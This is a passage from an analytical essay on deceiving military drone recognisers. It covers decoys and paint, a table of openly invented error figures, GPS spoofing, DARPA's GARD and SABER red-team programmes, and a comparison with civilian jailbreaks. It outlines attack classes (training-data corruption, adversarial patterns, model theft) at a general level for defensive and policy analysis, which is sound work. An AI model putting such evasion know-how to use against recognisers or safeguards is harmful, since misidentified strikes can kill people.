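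*Russia 'uses dummy soldiers' to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) and the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported in November 2026 that Russian troops were setting out mannequins to distract drones that use machine vision. These reports describe what the mannequins are for, but they are not evidence that any drone has attacked one by mistake.

### What decoys do to a rule wrapper

Decoys change the mix of objects the recogniser has to classify. In the earlier example, the commander's small zone held 20 armoured vehicles and 100 other objects, and the recogniser passed 19 valid targets and one wrong one. Suppose the enemy adds 20 decoys, and the recogniser mistakes 80% of them for armoured vehicles. Or suppose the enemy paints its vehicles so that the recogniser misses half of them.

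| Enemy's action | Valid targets passed | Wrong targets passed | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| Paint | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| Decoys | 19 | 17 | 47% |
| Paint and decoys | 10 | 17 | 63% |

These figures are invented, and most of the extra wrong targets are dummies. The recogniser has not changed since its tests, but the enemy has made the test results a poor guide to how it performs in the zone. A commander who relies on them will trust the drone too much. A convincing decoy may also deceive the operator and the scouts whose report the commander used to draw the zone, which would be a common-cause failure.

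Paint can't change the distance between a target and a clinic, so the wrapper's measured conditions should withstand most visual tricks. An enemy could still attack them, for example by forging satellite signals so that the drone miscalculates its position. If drones never strike within 300 metres of a clinic, the enemy may also notice and park its tanks there. The wrapper would still be working correctly, but the drone's own commander would have a reason to remove the condition.

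### What DARPA has and hasn't tested

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has worked on this problem since 2019 without settling how large it is. Its first programme was Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). In announcing it, DARPA (2019) gave the example of a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car's software read it as a 45 mph speed limit, though a person would still have recognised it. Existing defences protected only against particular attacks that their designers had chosen in advance, and DARPA wanted broader ones.

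Attacks were also becoming more effective against defences while needing less knowledge of the target system, according to DARPA's *GARD* page. In 2021 the programme's researchers released public tools, including Armory, a virtual testbed. Researchers can use it to try a defence against known attacks, then vary the scenario to check that the result holds (DARPA, 2021).

GARD was due to wind down in fiscal 2024. A DARPA official told DefenseScoop (2024) that it had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and that the Pentagon's AI office had received some of the tools. A state-of-the-art defence can still fail often, so the official's claim does not show how well a fielded recogniser would resist an enemy.

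DARPA identified this gap when it introduced its current programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they had complete control over the data and access to the AI's inner workings. The results therefore don't necessarily carry over to military operations. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, said nobody had a well-developed way to test AI systems already on the battlefield for such weaknesses.

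DARPA's SABER is meant to build a red team, which plays the enemy, and send it against autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft in a series of realistic exercises over 24 months. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025) lists three kinds of attack that concern the military: corrupting the training data, placing patterns on objects, and stealing the model. Bastian is also interested in how an enemy might combine methods. DARPA does not appear to have published results from the exercises.

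DARPA's programme covers recognisers and similar systems, but excludes language models. DARPA said that some experience of attacking language models could probably still transfer, which gives the analogy modest support. A good tester's habits, such as adapting to the defence, may carry over even if the failure rates do not.

### Do civilian failure rates overstate the military risk?

A battlefield enemy arguably differs from a jailbreaker in having few tries, poor feedback and usually no access to the model. The drone also has a narrower task than a chat classifier, which has to judge text on any subject. The drone's recogniser chooses among a few labels, and the wrapper checks several conditions that have nothing to do with appearance. If a deception hides a vehicle, the drone holds its fire.

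Part of this argument is well supported. Hartnett's outdoor test and Shrestha's simulation both suggest that patterns that work on a computer can fail at real distances and angles. The claim about access is plausible, but nobody has published how often armies recover working recognisers from crashed drones. The claim about the narrow task is weaker than it looks, because the recogniser produces only a few kinds of output but can encounter an unlimited variety of scenes. No study here has compared a chat guardrail with a military recogniser under equally determined attack.

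On the opposite view, an enemy who controls the scene doesn't need a delicate printed pattern if a tarpaulin or a plywood tank will do, so tests of patterns may measure the wrong threat. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that there are already cheap, simple ways to hide vehicles and make decoys. The developer also can't ban the enemy, fixes may come slowly, and a single wrong strike can kill people, which a later update can't undo.

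An enemy can change what a recogniser sees, and Russia's decoy drones show that armies do this on a large scale. Moore's remark about tyres supports the claim that crude changes confuse recognisers, but doesn't show how often. The claims about slow repair and captured hardware are reasonable inferences. There is no public count of people killed because an enemy deceived a recogniser.

Both views could be right, because they concern different parts of the same product:

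$$\text{expected harm} = \text{occasions} \times \text{chance of error} \times \text{harm per error}$$

Arguments that the military risk is lower are mostly about how often the system errs, while arguments that it is higher are largely about how much harm each error does. A recogniser that errs a tenth as often as a chat guardrail would still do more expected harm over the same number of occasions if each error were 100 times as bad. We can't estimate a weapon's error rate or the harm per error from civilian jailbreak rates.

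Exercises like SABER's could supply the middle one. The most informative version would compare two red teams, one limited to what it could observe from the ground and the other given a captured drone to practise on. The difference between their success rates would show how much an army gains by keeping its recogniser out of enemy hands.
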